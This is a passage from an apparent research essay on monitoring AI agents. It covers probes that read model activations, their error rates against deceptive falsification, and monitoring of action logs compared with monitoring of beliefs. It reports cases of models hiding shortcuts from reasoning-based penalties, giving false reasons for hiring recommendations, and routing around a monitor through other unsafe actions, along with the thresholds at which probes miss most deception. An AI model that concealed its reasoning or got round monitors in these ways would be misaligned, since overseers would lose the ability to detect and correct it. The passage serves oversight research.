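Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model can then avoid part of the penalty by mentioning fewer of its shortcuts, even if it takes as many as before. If it goes from omitting 10% of them to omitting 40%, a labeller that reads only the reasoning will miss four times as many. The developer will see fewer shortcuts in the text and may conclude that the model has improved.

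Even without that mistake, the text may leave out some of the agent's reasons. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a language model that interviews job candidates. The model might base its recommendation on race or gender but give other reasons. They therefore recommend looking for beliefs inside the model.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

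Some critics hold that a language model cannot have beliefs, because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth along the way. A model might likewise represent which statements are true because this helps it predict text. They leave open whether any model does, and propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

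- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

A stored belief in a BDI program can be false or contradict other stored beliefs and still count as a belief, because the programmer has decided what each entry means. Nobody has decided what a neural network's activations mean, so accuracy and coherence serve as evidence of what they represent.

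To read activations, researchers usually train a *probe*, a separate classifier that receives the activations but not the text. High accuracy does not prove that a probe detects beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that classified statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probe had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. A probe could also respond to other properties that coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online.

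Testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing its activations. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, researchers can push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether it now recommends a newspaper. This resembles deleting the rover's belief by hand, but the result is harder to interpret because nobody has a full account of how the model turns beliefs into output.

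Researchers usually train such probes on statements whose truth they know, so the training labels record whether d is true rather than whether the agent believes it (Bd). The two agree wherever the agent is right. If a probe learned only to recognise true statements, the property "always, Bd implies d" would pass verification even for an agent with false beliefs, which are the ones an engineer most needs to find. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and leave detecting systematically false ones for later.

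### Error rates of probes

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on agents that use tools under pressure. The probe for *falsification* had an AUROC of 0.979, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen case of falsification a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

The probe also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and equivocation, caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold. False alarms accumulate over turns as label errors do over states. If they are independent, an honest run of 50 turns has a 64% chance of triggering at least one at the 2% threshold and a 39% chance at the 1% threshold.

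The probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that acted. The agents ran on Gemini, and the researchers replayed their runs through GLM-4.7-Flash. The result shows that falsification leaves traces in a run that can be detected in another model's activations, but it does not show what Gemini believed.

A single probe may also not suit every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best universal probe improved on their baseline by only 0.032 on the same measure. Choosing a suitable probe for each type of deception raised the improvement to 0.108. They chose the probes after seeing the results, but tests on artificial data suggest the same gain is possible if engineers know the type of deception in advance. The choice of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.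 Two teams that train their probes with different instructions could therefore get quite different labels for "the agent intends to deceive" from the same agent.

### The case for monitoring actions alone

Given these error rates, an engineer might reasonably stop labelling beliefs and goals, and check only what the agent does. This is enough for many requirements. For example, "Do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" refers to two events that a log can record, and a shop that ships unpaid goods loses money whatever its agent believed. If the gateway writes the log, the agent also cannot change a label by wording its reasoning differently.

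Logs can replace beliefs in some requirements. They record which messages the agent has received, so an engineer can require that the agent never ships an order before a payment confirmation has appeared in its input. This requirement is closer to the knowledge operator than to a stored belief, because it concerns the information available to the agent. Meeting it does not show that the agent took the confirmation into account.

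Checking only actions makes it hard to tell honest mistakes from lies. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the log shows no refund. The agent may have misread a reply from the payment system, or it may have said whatever would end the conversation. The log may be the same in both cases, even though a misreading calls for a clearer reply from the payment system and a lie calls for a different agent.

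Herrmann and Levinstein point out that behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs, since true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one. They also argued in 2024 that language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much about their beliefs. Agents that work through long tasks with tools now provide far more behaviour to study. This weakens the second argument, but it does not separate the effects of beliefs from those of goals.

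Ignoring goals also causes practical problems. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. If a label had shown that an agent was still pursuing the blocked goal, the operators might have known to stop the task. This is only one study, but any monitor that judges each action separately could have the same problem.

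The less reliable labels are probably best used to select runs for people to read, while rules based on the log determine which actions are blocked. A false alarm then takes up a reader's time instead of interrupting the agent. The amount of reading can still be large. If a probe flags 2% of 10,000 neutral turns a day, people have 200 false alarms to read daily, in addition to any real cases.
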